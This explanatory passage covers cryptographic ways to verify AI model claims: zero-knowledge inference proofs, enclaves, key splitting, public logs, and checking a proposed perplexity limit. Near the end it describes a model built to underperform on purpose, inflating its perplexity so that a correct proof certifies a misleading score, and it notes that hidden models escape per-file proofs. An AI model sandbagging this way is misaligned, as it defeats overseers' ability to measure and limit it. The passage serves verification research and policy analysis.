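| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

FlashProve is fast for its size partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If an evaluator wanted proofs of 300 answers of that length, they would take

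300 × 92.5 = 27,750 seconds,

or just under eight hours on one chip, and cost about $19. Price is therefore no reason to refuse a proof for an important test on a model of this size.

Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It also doesn't check the random choices that a model normally makes between likely words.

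More fundamentally, these systems don't prove what the original model did. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so the same question can produce different answers. A proof needs an exact calculation, so both teams converted their models to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's disagreed with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company could solve this by serving the whole-number version, if its customers accepted the small loss of accuracy.

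Song proposes to leave the normal model unchanged and spot-check its calculations, allowing for rounding. If half the calculations in a group are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 0.5^105. Even a cheat who tried 2^64 times would have about a 2^-41 chance of success, or one in two trillion. But at the standard settings, a company that skipped slightly less than half the work could still pass. Song's full proofs also cover much smaller models so far, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds.

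Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes revealing only part of a committed calculation. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its proofs, which cover only parts of the calculation, took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. At the rate for the largest model, one machine would need about 80,000 years to prove a training run on 10 trillion tokens. A practical proof would have to check only a sample of the training steps, which could easily miss a few forbidden documents.

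A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide an evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. An enclave can protect both sides' secrets, so the better choice depends on whether the evaluator is more worried about leaked questions or tampered hardware.

### Splitting a secret

Some secrets have to exist somewhere, such as the key to a watermark or to an encrypted copy of a model. Clipper's designers planned to split each key between two agencies. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of a compromise each year, independent of the others. A thief who needs both halves succeeds with a probability of

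0.02² = 0.04%.

With three holders, any two of whom can act together, the figure is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

The two-of-three scheme, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and the line rises by 3 at each step. The three holders receive the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

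Requiring several holders to act together risks deadlock. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable or refusing, a scheme that needs both of two holders fails 9.75% of the time, while one that needs any two of three fails only 0.7% of the time. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because it needed all three trustees to decrypt the votes and one had lost their key. It then switched to requiring any two of the three.

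Splitting a key takes almost no computation, regardless of the size of the model it protects. OpenAI could split the key to the encrypted model it kept after the Hugging Face attack, giving one share to an evaluator and keeping another. Neither could run the model alone, though OpenAI could still delete it. The risk returns when the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists in one place. For some keys, each holder can instead do part of the calculation, so nobody assembles the whole key.

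Doing the same with a model's weights is much slower. PUMA, a research system from 2023, split the work of a Llama model with 7 billion weights between three computers and took about five minutes per token. Later systems are faster but still far from practical for a long test on a frontier model.

### Logs that expose a dishonest holder

In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued a false certificate for Google. Most browsers would have accepted it as proof that they had reached the real Google. Chrome rejected it because Google had built into the browser a list of the keys its own sites could use. DigiNotar found the intrusion within days but told the public nothing. Someone used the certificate to spy on about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, until a Gmail user there noticed Chrome's warning and reported it in late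 August. Investigators counted at least 531 false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt that September.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to a log, but nobody can remove one without being detected. Each log combines its entries' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash covers every entry. Proving that a certificate is among a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that are not in the logs. A thief can still issue a false certificate, but has to publish it for the victim's browser to accept it. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

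The logs only work if somebody reads them. People also have to compare copies, since a dishonest operator might show one history to the victim and another to everyone else.

Apple already uses a public log for some of its AI services. Its devices send requests only to Apple AI servers running software listed there, so researchers can inspect every version that handles users' data. An AI developer could log the hash of each model it serves. A log could also discourage selective reporting. If a company had to register each outside evaluation before it began, the public would notice when a report never appeared. For a watermark, the company could log every use of the secret key by police or regulators, with the details hashed until an investigation was over. But someone who had copied the key could use it elsewhere without leaving an entry. Browsers can reject certificates that aren't logged,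 but a forged watermark would still fool anyone who trusts the mark.

### Checking a perplexity score

A proposal from OpenAI shows what these methods could do together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported how well its models predict text and suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure eight days later. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for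 pacing the frontier*.

The measure is perplexity, which is lower for a model that predicts better. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is

(2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4,

as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the measurements cover 13 models and use text from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training. The company could let others check a future score as follows.

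1. OpenAI publishes the hash of the model.
2. Only then does an outside evaluator choose the text and publish its hash, so OpenAI can't have trained on the text or picked it to suit the model.
3. An enclave computes the score, or OpenAI computes it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof.
4. A public log records the hashes, the score and the date.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for all the leading companies. The evaluator would have to keep the texts secret to reuse them. This favours an enclave, because with a zero-knowledge proof OpenAI would see the texts and the evaluator would need new ones for the next model.

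Perplexity suits these methods better than most safety claims do, because a program can calculate it without human judgement. At Sable's speed, a test on a million tokens would take one chip about 6.3 hours. FlashProve would need about 2.5 hours on the much larger Maverick. Both systems would first need an extension that adds up the probabilities of a given text.

The whole-number version would distort the score, however. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original's, which is a difference in loss of

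ln(1.083) ≈ 0.08.

Cotra and colleagues found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If both figures use natural logarithms, the conversion would hide about six months of progress. This comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but a limit would need strict rules on how companies convert their models.

| Method | What it could show about the score | What people would still have to trust |
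|---|---|---|
| Hashes | OpenAI fixed the model before it saw the text | OpenAI's report of the score |
| Enclave | The agreed program computed the score from that model and text | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A whole-number version of that model got the score | The conversion from the original model |
| Split key | No holder could read the secret text alone | The holders not to conspire |
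| Public log | Everyone sees the same scores and dates | The company to log every model |

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but companies might not have to publish their scores. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a model had not crossed the limit without revealing its score, much as an information barrier shows only a green light.

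### What a correct score would leave open

A proof that a score is correct doesn't make perplexity a good measure of ability. Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

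Scores from different companies may not be comparable either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is e², or 7.4. The other uses 200 longer tokens, so its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

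A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing one. A subtler version might assign a probability of 10^-100 to one token in every thousand, which adds about 0.23 to the average loss and raises perplexity by 26%. The model would remain as useful as before on nearly everything else, and an enclave would certify the inflated score because it was computed correctly.

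To catch this, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. That requires the kind of access these verification methods were meant to avoid. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because they expect people to notice blatant cheating and improve the rules.

These methods also can't show that a company has no other models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Kaplan's chart included three internal models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. If Anthropic had left them out, every hash and proof for the remaining models would still have been valid, because a proof covers only the file that the developer supplies.

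Inspectors would have to look for hidden models in other ways, such as comparing a company's chips and electricity use with the work it declares. Large training runs are the easiest to find, but a dangerous model may not need one. 机器之心 also quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, and many took far fewer. A run a tenth that size needs roughly 5,000 H100 chips for two months. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could describe that use as ordinary customer traffic.
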